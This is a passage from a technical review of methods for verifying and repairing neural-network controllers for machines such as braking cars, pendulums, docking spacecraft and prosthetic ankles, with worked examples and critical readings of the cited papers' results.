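2. Find a connected piece of the set B ≤ 0 that lies entirely within the boxes kept. Each hidden neuron of B switches on or off along a flat surface, and these surfaces cut the state space into regions in which B is linear. Starting from a state with B < 0, the algorithm moves from region to region, using linear programs to find the faces that the set B < 0 crosses.
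3. Check that B is positive around this piece, out to the furthest point a single step could reach. Otherwise a trajectory could jump to another piece of B ≤ 0, which might not be safe.

The algorithm certified a set in both of its case studies on a 2020 laptop. The last column covers steps 2 and 3.

| System | States | Hidden neurons in B | Step 1 | Steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1.2 s | 8.3 s |
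| Bicycle | 3 | 10 | 9.5 s | 8.8 s |

The number of regions limits the method. Twenty neurons in two dimensions can produce at most 211 regions, while 64 neurons in six dimensions can produce 83 million. In tests by Vaisi and colleagues on two-dimensional barriers, doubling the neurons from 32 to 64 roughly quadrupled the median time.

Step 3 depends on a Lipschitz constant for the closed loop, and the value of 0.8 used for the pendulum looks too low. The pendulum's next angle is its current angle plus 0.01 times its angular velocity, so the true constant is at least 1. The error is probably harmless, because the formula for the search distance leaves a wide margin and the pendulum moves little in a step of 0.01 seconds.

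The network model of the machine leaves a bigger gap. It was fitted to 2,000 samples of the true equations, and the proof applies to the model without bounding the model's error. For the bicycle, no finite error bound can hold over the whole safe region, because the equations contain the tangent of the handlebar angle. The tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°, and the region extends to 2 radians, or about 115°.

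Where the true dynamics are Lipschitz, a grid can supply the missing bound. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, measure the largest model error ê at the points of a grid and use

ε = ê + (L_f + L_m)‖Δ‖/2

as the bound between them. L_f and L_m are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and of the model, and Δ lists the grid spacings. The certificate then has to satisfy its condition on the model with an extra margin of ε times its own Lipschitz constant. L_f has to come from physical knowledge, and the grid must cover disturbances and neighbouring machines as well. For a vehicle with two states, a predecessor with two more and one disturbance, 100 steps per variable already make 10¹⁰ points.

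### What an engineer can reuse after an edit

In Vaisi and colleagues' algorithm, only step 1 and the search distance in step 3 depend on the controller. After an edit, the engineer reruns step 1 and checks that the old certified set still lies within the boxes kept. If it does, and the search distance hasn't grown, the rest of the proof still holds. For the pendulum, this would cut the computation from 9.5 seconds to little more than 1.2.

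She can also bound the difference between the two networks directly, which is called differential verification. Suppose an edit lowers the first weight in the example from 0.3 to 0.29. This weight multiplies a neuron's output, which is at most 4, so the command falls by at most 0.04 m/s², and the stored bound of 4.08 becomes 4.04. For edits to earlier layers, the verifier carries bounds on the difference forward through the network. This usually gives a tighter bound than subtracting separate bounds for each network, because the two networks share most of their computation.

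Some edits can be certified before they are made. If h is fixed and the output layer has no activation function, the slack at each state is linear in the last layer's weights and biases. So if several versions of the last layer pass the test, every weighted average of them passes too. If that layer has ten trainable parameters, 11 verified versions can cover a ten-dimensional set of future edits. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for changes to the last layer of the dynamics model, but it requires a convex Lyapunov function.

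When retraining changes every layer, parts of the old proof may still hold. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store a certificate that gives a range for each neuron. If the inputs to a layer lie within their ranges, so do its outputs, and the final ranges imply the property. During retraining they add a few samples from the region that the property covers and penalise neurons that leave their ranges. They then go through three further steps:

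1. Check each layer against the stored ranges, which takes only arithmetic.
2. If a layer fails, try to verify the property again from scratch.
3. If that fails too, move the biases of the offending neurons back until the ranges hold, first widening the ranges as far as the property allows.

In the car's network, the stored range for speeds from 17.5 to 20 m/s gave a bound of 4.05. If retraining lowers the constant from 4.2 to 4.1, the first step gives 3.95 and fails. The true command in this range is still at least 4.55, so the second step, which uses linear bounds, succeeds. If the engineer had gone straight to the third step, she would have raised the bias to 4.15 and made the car brake harder at every distance.

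Pham and Sun tested the method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five possible advisories. The property forbids the advisory "no conflict" in a certain range of encounters. Ordinary retraining preserved the property in 37 of 42 networks. Their method preserved it in all 42, but so did retraining with a fifth of the original data. The method had to adjust the biases of only one network, which lowered that network's accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

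A preserved certificate guarantees nothing about the network's other behavior. In another of their experiments, a digit classifier learned two new digits at a time. After four rounds of retraining, it still had all 25 of its certificates but misclassified every test image of the digits 2 to 7.

The ACAS Xu property also falls far short of closed-loop safety, because it constrains a single advisory and its proof contains no equation for the aircraft's motion. A network that alternates between weak left and weak right turns satisfies the property and may still steer the aircraft straight into the other one. Invariance follows only if the input–output property is that the command is admissible at every state of C and slightly beyond. The CBF theorem then guarantees that trajectories starting in C stay there. Since that property splits into one braking threshold per box, the method of Pham and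 Sun could in principle store a certificate for each box.

In systems of many machines, reuse can follow the connections between them. Zhou and colleagues study string stability, which means that a disturbance doesn't grow as it passes along a line of vehicles. Each vehicle i has its own Lyapunov function V_i, which must satisfy

V_i(next state) ≤ Σ γ_ij V_j(x_j) + ψ‖d_i‖,

where the sum runs over the vehicle and its neighbours, the weights γ_ij add up to less than 1, and d_i is the disturbance. When five vehicles join a verified platoon of five and the old vehicles don't react to the new ones, only the new ones need checking. This cut the average verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. The total time fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds, because training took most of it. For a fourth drone joining a formation of three, the total fell from 706 to 360 seconds.

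Those experiments add machines without changing the existing controllers. But the inequality for vehicle i contains only that vehicle's controller, so after editing one vehicle's controller, the engineer has to recheck only that inequality if the functions V_i and the weights stay fixed. The certified property is still string stability, which doesn't by itself rule out a collision.

### Failed checks and time-outs

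A check can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither. A counterexample is a state at which the edited network violates the condition. The engineer should evaluate that state in the original equations, because a solver that stops splitting at a minimum width may return a box that may not contain a violation. A confirmed counterexample invalidates the proof for this h and this α, but the controller may still be safe, as with the car that braked at 3.5 m/s² and then at 5.

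If bound propagation fails even on its smallest boxes, the result is inconclusive, and Wang and colleagues stress that it doesn't disprove the barrier, because the bounds can be too loose. A time-out is also inconclusive, and it can depend on how the engineer poses the problem. Zhou and colleagues could not finish training and verification for a network of 10 power inverters within four hours when they treated every inverter separately. They finished in about 15 minutes by checking one representative of each group of equivalent inverters.

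The edited controller has no certificate until every box passes the check. With a Lyapunov function, the engineer can lower the level c until the certified region excludes the boxes that haven't passed. Shrinking the region isn't enough with a barrier function, because the CBF condition still allows h to fall at a level h = c above zero, so the smaller set h ≥ c need not be invariant. The engineer has to test the new boundary separately.

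Counterexamples are also useful for further training. Zhou and colleagues add 20 slightly perturbed copies of each to the training data and repeat the cycle. The platoon needed two rounds of training, the drones three, and the inverters six.

### Rounding and quantization

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron adds 64 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.0004. An error of that size in the braking command changes h' by 0.002 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. To cover this error, a proof has to show that the slack is at least some small positive amount, not just non-negative.

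The verifier's bounds are also sound only if it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Linear-programming solvers typically accept constraint violations of around 10⁻⁶. The algorithm of Vaisi and colleagues moves into a neighbouring region only if the optimum of a linear program is positive. Because of the solver's tolerance, it could miss a very thin region, including one where the set reaches the edge of the verified boxes.

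Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, changes the network far more. With 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004. If the last layer has 64 features of size up to 1, the braking command can change by up to 0.25 m/s². At 50 m and 20 m/s, a network that brakes at 4.5 m/s² can tolerate a change that large, but one that brakes at 4.1 m/s² cannot. The engineer should therefore treat quantization like any other edit, by verifying the quantized network or subtracting the worst-case change from the slack. If the hardware also rounds the command to fixed levels, she can use the sampled-data conditions.

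## Repairs that constrain the next step

When a verifier finds a state where a controller fails, the engineer can repair the network there instead of retraining it. Santa Cruz and colleagues gave the clearest early statement of the repair problem for a closed-loop controller.

They consider machines that move in discrete time,

x_{k+1} = f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k.

Let S be a set of starting states from which the network provably avoids the unsafe set for T steps. Let x* be a state outside S from which the next state is unsafe. The repaired network keeps its architecture and must meet three requirements:

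1. From every state in S, it still avoids the unsafe set for T steps.
2. From x*, the next state is safe.
3. The change in its weights and biases is as small as possible.

The first requirement is a finite-horizon guarantee, not invariance, and the method uses no control barrier function.

### A network whose pieces are its parameters

Because an ordinary ReLU network has no parameters reserved for particular states, Santa Cruz and colleagues use two-level lattice networks, in which every linear piece of the function has its own parameters. For a single input,

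u(x) = max over groups j of (min over pieces i in group j of ℓ_i(x)), with ℓ_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i.

One row of the first layer holds w_i and b_i. The later layers only select a piece, and the repair does not change them. The engineer finds the piece that produced a bad command by evaluating all the pieces at x* and tracing which one the later layers select.

Suppose that at 20 m/s the braking car's network computes

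k = max(min(9 − 0.1p, 4.5), 0).

At 50 m, the piece 9 − 0.1p is active and the car brakes at 4 m/s². Suppose a repair has to raise this to 4.7. The first optimisation, called the local problem, changes only the active piece, for example by raising the 9 to 9.7. Because the state x* is fixed, the next state is linear in the coefficients w_i and b_i. The second requirement, that the next state lie outside the unsafe set, is therefore a linear constraint if that set has a single flat face. If the set has several faces, the next state has to lie beyond at least one of them, and the engineer can solve one convex problem per face.

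After this change the network still brakes at only 4.5 m/s², because the minimum now selects the other piece. A second optimisation, the global problem, therefore changes the remaining pieces until the repaired piece is active at x*. The repaired piece must be the lowest in its own group, and every other group must contain a piece that is no higher. In the example, raising the 4.5 to 4.7 is enough. The global problem is also convex. The algorithm fails if either problem has no solution, even though another repair may exist, because the constraints are sufficient but not necessary.

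Even this small repair changes the braking at other distances, raising it from 1 to 1.7 m/s² at 80 m. Both problems therefore need further constraints that protect S.

### How far a trajectory can get in T steps

The protection comes from a bound on distance. Let β be an upper bound on the length of the first step from any state in S, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop. Each step is then at most L times as long as the one before, so step k + 1 has length at most βL^k. Adding up the steps gives

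‖x_T − x_0‖ ≤ β(1 + L + L² + … + L^T).

(The sum in Santa Cruz and colleagues' bound has one more term than it needs, since it could stop at L^{T−1}.) If the right-hand side is smaller than the distance d between S and the unsafe set, no trajectory from S can reach the unsafe set within T steps.

The repair method keeps β at the original network's value and solves for the L at which the bound equals d. Every piece of the repaired network must satisfy both limits. With β = 0.5 and d = 5, the sum may be at most 10.

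| Horizon T | Largest L allowed |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.20 |
| 9 steps | 1.00 |
| 20 steps | 0.92 |
| unlimited | 0.90 |

So for horizons longer than nine steps, the closed loop has to bring neighbouring states closer together at every step. Good controllers often do this, but the formula for L cannot show it:

L = L_f + L_g‖w‖R + ‖w‖G + L_g‖b‖.

L_f and L_g are Lipschitz constants of f and g, R is the largest norm of any state in the workspace, and G is the largest norm of g there. The norms of w and b are the largest among the pieces. The third term measures how the command varies with the state, and the terms with L_g measure how the effect of a given command varies. (The algorithm listing in the 2021 version takes R and G over S instead. That can be too small, because trajectories leave S. Even the correct version assumes that the workspace confines them.)

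None of these terms can be negative, so feedback can never reduce L. A controller that steers every trajectory back to the target has the same L as that controller with all its signs reversed. L_f alone is at least 1 for any machine whose position enters the model in the usual way, because starting one metre further back puts the next position one metre further back. For the braking car with steps of 0.1 s, L_f is 1.05.

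The network from the previous section, whose command changes by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre and 0.45 m/s² per m/s, has L ≈ 1.10. If the car starts 150 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the first step has length at most 2.06 (2 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed), and the bound passes 150 after just over two seconds. Even without braking, the car would take 7.5 seconds to reach the obstacle.

The guarantee ends after T steps. To restart it, the engineer would have to show that the state is back in S, and a bound on distance cannot establish that.

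### The four-wheel car

Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated car that moves at 0.3 m/s and updates its turning rate every 0.01 s. The unsafe set lies beyond the line y = 3 m. They trained a network with 50 pieces in 10 groups on 1,850 examples from a conventional controller, after corrupting 25 examples near the line. The certified starts lie at least 3.25 m from the line. For T = 7 and β = 0.0865, this gives a limit of 1.42 for L.

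In the bad state, the car is 1 mm from the line and heading towards it at an angle of 0.2 radians. The original network turns the car further towards the line at 0.5 rad/s, and the car crosses it on the second step. The repaired network turns the car away at 9.9 rad/s. In a simulation of the published controller, the car comes within 0.1 mm of the line and then moves away. The two optimisations took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds.

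The repair works, but the example is a weak test of the theory. The car travels only 2.1 cm in seven steps, so a car that starts 3.25 m from the line stays safe under any controller. The repaired piece's published bias of −9.78 also violates the method's limit, because it contributes 0.098 to β and only 0.0865 is allowed. The problem sets no limit on the input, and at 9.9 rad/s and 0.3 m/s the car turns in a circle with a radius of 3 cm.

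The example doesn't quite fit the problem statement either. Turning changes the heading first and the position one step later, so no command at the bad state affects where the car is after one step. The repair presumably constrained the second step instead. A turning rate of 6.5 rad/s would have satisfied that constraint, but if the car had kept turning at that rate it would have crossed the line on the third step. (A one-step repair can also come too late altogether, when no command at the bad state avoids a later violation.)

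Santa Cruz and colleagues propose alternating repairs with a model checker so that each controller is safe at strictly more states than the one before. They present this as an advantage over barrier methods, which need a new barrier function for each enlarged set. Their theorem doesn't guarantee this progress, because it protects only S. The repaired state can't be added to S, since it is 0.001 from the unsafe set and β is 0.0865. A second repair could therefore undo the first unless the engineer includes the first repair's constraint in the second problem.

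### Imposing the barrier condition on the network's output

The CBF condition avoids the sum over future steps because it constrains only the present command, and its linearity in that command suits optimisation. Majd and colleagues used it in 2021 to repair ordinary ReLU networks. They choose one layer and minimise

Σ ‖y_n − t_n‖² + δ,

where y_n is the repaired network's output at sample n, t_n is the original target, and δ bounds the change in every weight and bias of that layer. At each sample in the region to be repaired, the output must also satisfy the safety condition.

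Repairing the last layer is a quadratic program. Repairing an earlier layer requires a binary variable for every later ReLU at every sample, which makes the problem mixed-integer and much slower to solve. In some experiments, however, no change to the last layer satisfied the constraints, a problem that did not appear with hidden layers.

Their controller example is a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without entering a disc of radius 0.2 centred at (−1.5, −3). The barrier condition is L_g h u + γh ≥ 0, where h is the squared distance from the centre minus 0.2². They add a relaxed Lyapunov condition for the goal and repair the last layer using 100 reference trajectories. After the repair, all the simulated paths they plot avoid the disc, and the commands stay close to the original ones far from the disc. The barrier condition constrains only the forward speed, because turning on the spot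 does not change h. A robot heading straight for the disc can satisfy it by slowing down.

The optimisation enforces the condition only at the sampled states, so invariance doesn't follow. At the samples where the condition matters most, the optimum usually meets it with equality, because more slack would reduce accuracy, so a slightly different state may violate it. An engineer could require a margin at each sample and use the grid argument from the previous section, but the samples would have to cover all of C and a little beyond, and states taken from 100 trajectories don't cover that region.

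Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, acknowledge this limit and alternate repair with verification. After each repair, a verifier looks for inputs that still violate the constraint, and the next repair includes them. If this loop ends, the constraint holds throughout the chosen region. If that constraint is the CBF condition and the region covers C and its surroundings, C is invariant. The loop may never end, though, and the paper uses it only to keep the ankle angle of a powered prosthesis within a range. The largest network they repaired had 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and repairing it took up to 10 hours.

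### Patching a single linear region

Both methods change weights that the network also uses at other states. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights unchanged and add a small second network. Their method, REASSURE, starts from a bad input and finds the linear region around it, a polytope A. A linear program then finds the smallest affine correction c(x) that brings the output within the specified limits everywhere in A.

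A mask m(x) confines the correction to A. It equals 1 in A and falls to 0 once any of the inequalities that define A fails by 1/γ, where γ is a steepness that the engineer chooses. If K is an upper bound on |c(x)|, the patch is

max(0, c + Km − K) − max(0, −c + Km − K).

Where m = 1 this equals c, and where m = 0 it is zero. The patched network is still a continuous ReLU network.

In their worked example, the output is

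y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂),

and it has to stay between 0 and 2 on the unit square. Where both neurons are active, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The printed correction, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, lowers this to 2, but it also lowers the output at the corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which the specification forbids. The correction (1 − 5x₁)/4 satisfies both limits, and its largest change is also 1. The slip is in the example and not in the method, whose linear program covers the whole region.

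Fu and Li prove that a patch exists for every bad region A and that, if γ is large enough, the patch changes nothing in regions that don't touch A. Neighbouring regions that met the specification still meet it. No other repair that is linear on A has a smaller maximum change in the output.

These theorems do not involve the machine's dynamics, but they combine well with a control barrier function (CBF). The CBF condition involves only the command at the present state, so it still holds wherever the patch leaves the command unchanged. If the patch makes every command admissible in A and in the thin border around it, and the old commands were admissible everywhere else in and around C, then C is invariant. A guarantee over T steps does not carry over in this way, because a trajectory from S that crosses A may leave it at a different state and continue along a path that the old proof did not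 cover.

To use REASSURE this way, the engineer has to express the CBF condition as fixed limits on the output, for instance by requiring the hardest braking that any state in a region needs throughout that region, as in the box checks of the previous section. She also has to find every bad region first, since a patch for one gives no guarantee for another that the verifier has missed.

A steep patch edge also makes the repair sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a patch adds 0.5 m/s² of braking and γ is 10 per metre. The extra braking then disappears within 0.1 m of A, a slope of 5 m/s² per metre. If the measured gap is wrong by half a metre, the car may apply the unpatched command inside A. A gentler edge would reduce this risk, but it changes the commands at more of the surrounding states.

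Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance network with three inputs. REASSURE repaired all 87 bad regions in 2.5 seconds. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent, and none of the 79 correct regions they checked became incorrect. An earlier method that changes a layer's weights also repaired every region but reduced accuracy to 85.6 per cent. The 87 patches add an average of 66 parameters each, or about 5,700 in total, to a network that had about 3,000. This makes later verification harder.

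The 2023 prosthesis study reports far worse results for REASSURE under a constraint that limited how much the ankle command could change from one time step to the next. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Method | Violations repaired | Safe samples that became faulty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer repair | 98% | 0.2% | 112 s |
| REASSURE | 19% | 85% | 30 s |
| Fine-tuning | 88% | 2.5% | 8 s |
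| Retraining | 98% | 0.3% | 101 s |

These figures seem to contradict the theorems, probably because of the form of the constraint. The previous ankle command is one of the network's inputs, so the limits on the output change with the input, while REASSURE's specification fixes them for a whole region. The CBF condition has the same form, so applying REASSURE to it without first converting it to fixed limits is likely to cause similar problems. Plain retraining did almost as well as the mixed-integer repair, though it offers no guarantee even at the samples.

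### Later work

Two papers from 2026 extend the guarantee beyond a fixed number of steps. The local repair by Lv and colleagues, described earlier, covers all future steps, but unlike a patch tested against a single unchanged h, it needs extra conditions where trajectories cross the edge of the repaired box.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) classify Safe-by-Repair as a method that derives a repair from a single step. They argue that such methods leave a hard task to whoever supplies the unsafe set, which would have to include every state from which a violation is already unavoidable. Their method derives its constraints from a failed reachability analysis over many steps, and it can change a command well before the state at which the violation appears.

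## Repairs that account for later steps

A one-step test may first reject a command when it is already too late to keep the machine safe. Suppose the car's network coasts at 20 m/s and updates its command every 0.1 s, so the car covers 2 m per step. The next state first becomes unsafe when the bumper is already at the obstacle, where no command can help. The car had to start braking 40 m from the obstacle, 20 steps earlier, but the coasting command passes the test at every step in between.

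### States that are already lost

The losing set contains every state from which no sequence of permitted commands can keep the machine safe forever. It includes the unsafe set, and its complement is the largest controlled invariant set. For the car, the losing set contains the states with p < v²/10, such as p = 30 m and v = 20 m/s.

The losing set depends on the commands available. Kresse and colleagues define it for a finite list of commands, each held until the next update. If the car could only coast or brake at 3 m/s², it would need v²/6 metres to stop from speed v, so a state with a 50 m gap at 20 m/s would already be in the losing set.

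A valid CBF provides this knowledge in advance. Every state in C has a permitted input that keeps the machine in C, so if C contains no unsafe state, it cannot overlap the losing set. The car's set, p ≥ v²/8, is separated from the losing set by a distance of v²/40, or 10 m at 20 m/s. A repair then only has to make each command admissible at the present state, with the sampled-data margin if the controller is digital.

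A repair that treats every state outside C as unrecoverable is safe, but it may brake earlier than necessary, because the car can still stop from some of those states.

Without a CBF, the engineer has to find the losing set some other way. Computing it exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, so repair methods either evaluate whole trajectories or search for the parts of it that matter.

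### Protecting the starts that already work

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, judge each edit by the trajectories it produces. Their algorithm, ISAR (Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair), works as follows:

1. Divide the starting states into small regions and run a verifier on each. The regions that pass are protected.
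2. Simulate 100 random starts from every region. A region needs repair if any of them fails.
3. Pick the failing region with the best average result and change all the network's weights at random, over and over, keeping changes that improve an objective. Occasionally keep a worse one, so that the search can leave a local optimum.
4. Add the repaired regions to the protected ones and continue with the next failing region.
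5. Run the verifier on every region again.

The objective in the third step is

average margin of the failing starts + λ × average log(margin) of the protected starts.

The margin measures by how much a trajectory meets its task and is negative if the trajectory fails. One test system is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its margin is the smallest distance to either limit during the run.

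Lu and colleagues call the logarithm a barrier in the optimisation sense. The logarithm of a protected trajectory's margin falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the search away from weights that would make that trajectory fail. This barrier is a function of the network's weights, evaluated on sampled trajectories, whereas a CBF is a function of the machine's state. The logarithm can therefore steer the search, but it proves nothing about unsampled starting states.

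It may not even do much of the protecting. The algorithm replaces the logarithm with −1,000 when a protected start fails, but then averages over all protected samples. With the vehicle's 141 protected regions, one lost start lowers the objective by 1,000/14,100, or about 0.07, and a modest gain elsewhere can outweigh that. What really protects the sampled starts is a separate rule that rejects any weights under which one of them fails. (That rule matters all the more because the printed formula for accepting worse changes has the wrong sign and would accept all of them.)

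The second test system is Mountain Car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must reach a hilltop, here within 110 seconds. The table compares ISAR with the same search run without protection.

| System | Search | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | ISAR | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 0 of 141 |
| Underwater vehicle | unprotected | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 |
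| Mountain Car | ISAR | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 0 of 366 |
| Mountain Car | unprotected | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repairs on the vehicle, but it reduced the number on Mountain Car by about a third. A region counts as repaired if none of its 100 sampled starts failed, which only rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, failure from more than about 3 per cent of the region. The number of regions the verifier could certify rose far less, from 141 to 173 of the vehicle's 2,000 and from 366 to 469 of Mountain Car's 900. These proofs also cover only the first 30 seconds for the vehicle and 110 seconds for Mountain Car.

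The algorithm also does not guarantee that a protected region will pass the final verification, because the search checks only samples from the region. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that no protected region failed in their tests. At the reported average of 233 seconds per region, one verification pass for the vehicle takes about 130 processor-hours.

A longer version, *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), reports the same repair rates and compares ISAR with reinforcement learning, imitation of a safe controller, and shielding. It concludes that only ISAR kept every verified region safe while repairing others. It also shows that the running time grows with the square of the number of regions, so halving the width of the regions in two dimensions multiplies the time by 16.

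### Tracing a failure back to an earlier command

Unlike ISAR, which uses the verifier before and after the search, ReachECO by Kresse and colleagues uses it to decide which commands to change. They named the method after engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers apply to a finished circuit.

The method needs a controller that divides the state space into a grid of boxes, called policy cells, and issues the same command throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues use differentiable weightless controllers, which engineers can train by gradient descent like neural networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables. The circuit compares each input with a series of thresholds, which form the grid. In their cruise-control example, a cell measures about 2.5 m by 5 m/s.

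ReachECO then alternates between a forward analysis and a backward search:

1. Cover the starting states with boxes, cut along the cell borders. For each box, compute a set that contains every possible next state and another that contains every state the machine may visit before the next update. The command is constant in the box, so this requires no bounds on a network's output.
2. Flag the box if the states visited in between touch the unsafe set, or if the next states touch the known part of the losing set. If no box fails, go on to the next time step.
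3. For a flagged box, try the other commands on a finite list. If none works, go back one step and look for commands that stay safe for two steps, then for three, and so on. Each command has to work for every state in its box, and every box it may lead to needs a safe command in turn.
4. Collect the safe continuations found for all the failures, and let a solver choose one command per cell that satisfies them all while staying close to the original controller.
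5. Resume the forward analysis at the earliest step that the changes affect.

We can apply this to the coasting car, treating each state as a point and allowing full braking as the only alternative. The analysis fails at step 20, when the bumper is at the obstacle. Searching backward, it first finds a safe continuation at 16 m, where full braking delays the collision until just after step 20. The repaired car therefore brakes from 16 m and crashes a tenth of a second later than before. The next failure moves the braking point back to 22 m, the one after that to 26 m, and so on until the car brakes from 40 m.

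When every listed command leads from a box into the known losing set, ReachECO adds the box to that set. This shortens later searches, which can stop at a state in that set instead of following the trajectory to the collision.

The fourth step is necessary because separate repairs can contradict each other. Suppose two boxes in the same cell lie ahead of an obstacle, one slightly to its left and the other slightly to its right. One needs to steer left and the other right, but the cell has only one command. ReachECO then looks for an earlier point to intervene, when the two groups of trajectories are still in different cells. If it gets back to the starting states without resolving the conflict, it returns "unknown".

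The method compiles the resulting list of cells and their new commands into a patch. For each repaired cell, the patch combines the controller's existing threshold comparisons into a signal that is on only in that cell. The signal selects a stored correction, which the patch adds to the controller's integer output. Outside the repaired cells, the correction is zero, so the command is unchanged bit for bit.

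Unlike a REASSURE patch, this patch needs no border where the correction fades out, because a controller that holds each command between updates is allowed to change its command abruptly from one cell to the next. However, the analysis assumes that the controller reads the state exactly, and a slightly wrong reading can select the neighbouring cell's command.

### What the theorems assume

The soundness theorem guarantees that, under any controller ReachECO returns, no trajectory from the starting set enters the unsafe set during the first T steps, including the time between updates. This requires the computed boxes to contain every state the real machine can reach, so the model must be exact or the boxes must allow for its error.

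The guarantee extends to all time if the analysis reaches a fixed point, meaning that the boxes for step k + 1 all lie within the region that the boxes for step k cover. A trajectory in that region is then in it at every later update, so the region is an invariant set for the sampled system, which the engineer has found without choosing a function h. The analysis has already shown that no trajectory from the region touches the unsafe set between updates.

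Like a barrier certificate, this proof applies to one closed loop, but it depends only on the cells that the boxes reach. It still holds after a later edit confined to other cells. After any other edit, the engineer can restart the analysis at the first step that reaches a changed cell.

The termination theorem assumes finitely many starting boxes, cells and commands, a finite T, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Each successful repair rules out the controller that failed, and only finitely many controllers are possible. The theorem puts no practical limit on the running time. With 11 alternative commands and about 6,700 cells in the cruise-control grid, the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

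Completeness is the most conditional of the three. ReachECO returns a certified controller if its search tries every command and some controller on the same grid passes ReachECO's box tests for T steps from every starting box, including the test against the final losing set. A weaker version of the first condition requires only that the search try the commands of one such controller. An "unknown" result doesn't prove that the machine is beyond repair, because a finer grid, tighter boxes or a longer list of commands might succeed.

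### Cruise control

The first test resembles the braking car. A vehicle approaches another that travels at constant speed, and the losing set again has the form p ≤ v²/(2b), but b is 100 m/s², 20 times the braking limit in the running example. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which collided in 12 to 33 per cent of sampled runs. ReachECO reached a fixed point for all five, which certified them for all time. None of the repaired controllers collided in 1,000 sampled runs, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

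The table covers starting gaps of up to 100 m. The last column gives the average change in the command, on a scale where 1 is full braking.

| Method | Losing set given | Certified | Time | States changed | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, same controllers | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
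| REASSURE, ReLU network | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Reinforcement learning, ReLU network | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The share of states changed favours patches over fine-tuning, because it counts any state where the command moves by more than a millionth. Fine-tuning shifts nearly every command a little, so it scores badly even where the shifts are harmless. By mean change, ReachECO ties with the fine-tuned ReLU network. ReachECO's corrections average about 0.44 in the few places it makes them, while the fine-tuning makes corrections of about 0.08 over nearly half the states. The 8.2 per cent presumably refers to the starting region. It can't refer to the whole grid, because the 91 repaired cells are only 1.4 per cent of it.

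The comparison with the ReLU rows is also loose because the ReLU network was a different controller. It collided in 12.7 per cent of runs before repair, less often than four of the five controllers that ReachECO repaired. REASSURE made the smallest change, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so it is unknown whether the repair was complete. The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on the same controllers, where ReachECO was clearly better on every measure.

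Knowing the losing set had a large effect on the time. For gaps up to 30 m, the averages over the five controllers were as follows.

| What ReachECO knew about the losing set | Time |
|---|---|
| only the unsafe set, without learning | 163 s |
| learned during the repair | 29 s |
| part of it computed beforehand | 11 s |
| learned, with full braking as the only alternative | 5 s |
| all of it | 3 s |

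With the whole losing set, every search was one step deep. Without the exact losing set, the search with 11 commands became infeasible for gaps up to 100 m, because it had to look 11 or more steps ahead. An engineer who has a CBF could expect a similar saving, since the complement of C can replace the losing set. Knowing which manoeuvre is safest would also save time, judging by the full-braking row.

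Those depths are small because the brakes are strong. From the highest closing speed in the test, about 140 m/s, the vehicle stops in 1.4 seconds, or 14 steps, whereas the car in the running example needs 40 steps from 20 m/s. With realistic brakes, the backward search would probably have to go much deeper, and the computation needed to search over several commands can grow exponentially with depth.

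### Docking and steering around obstacles

In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point while keeping its speed below a limit that tightens as it gets closer. The system has four state variables, and the analysis ran for more than 850 one-second steps before every box had reached the dock. ReachECO certified all three controllers, in 15 minutes to just over an hour. One needed no changes. Another needed changes in five cells, even though it had been safe in every sampled run.

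Before its repair, the third controller failed from about a quarter of the sampled starts in the certified region. The repair changed only 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the grid, but the patch took about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the controller itself. Patching every cell from which some safe state could become unsafe in one step, without checking which cells trajectories reach, would have taken at least 120,000 lookup tables.

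This long task was manageable because the failures were easy to avert, and the search never had to look more than two steps ahead. The guarantee also does not cover anything after docking, since the analysis drops any trajectory that reaches the dock within the speed limit.

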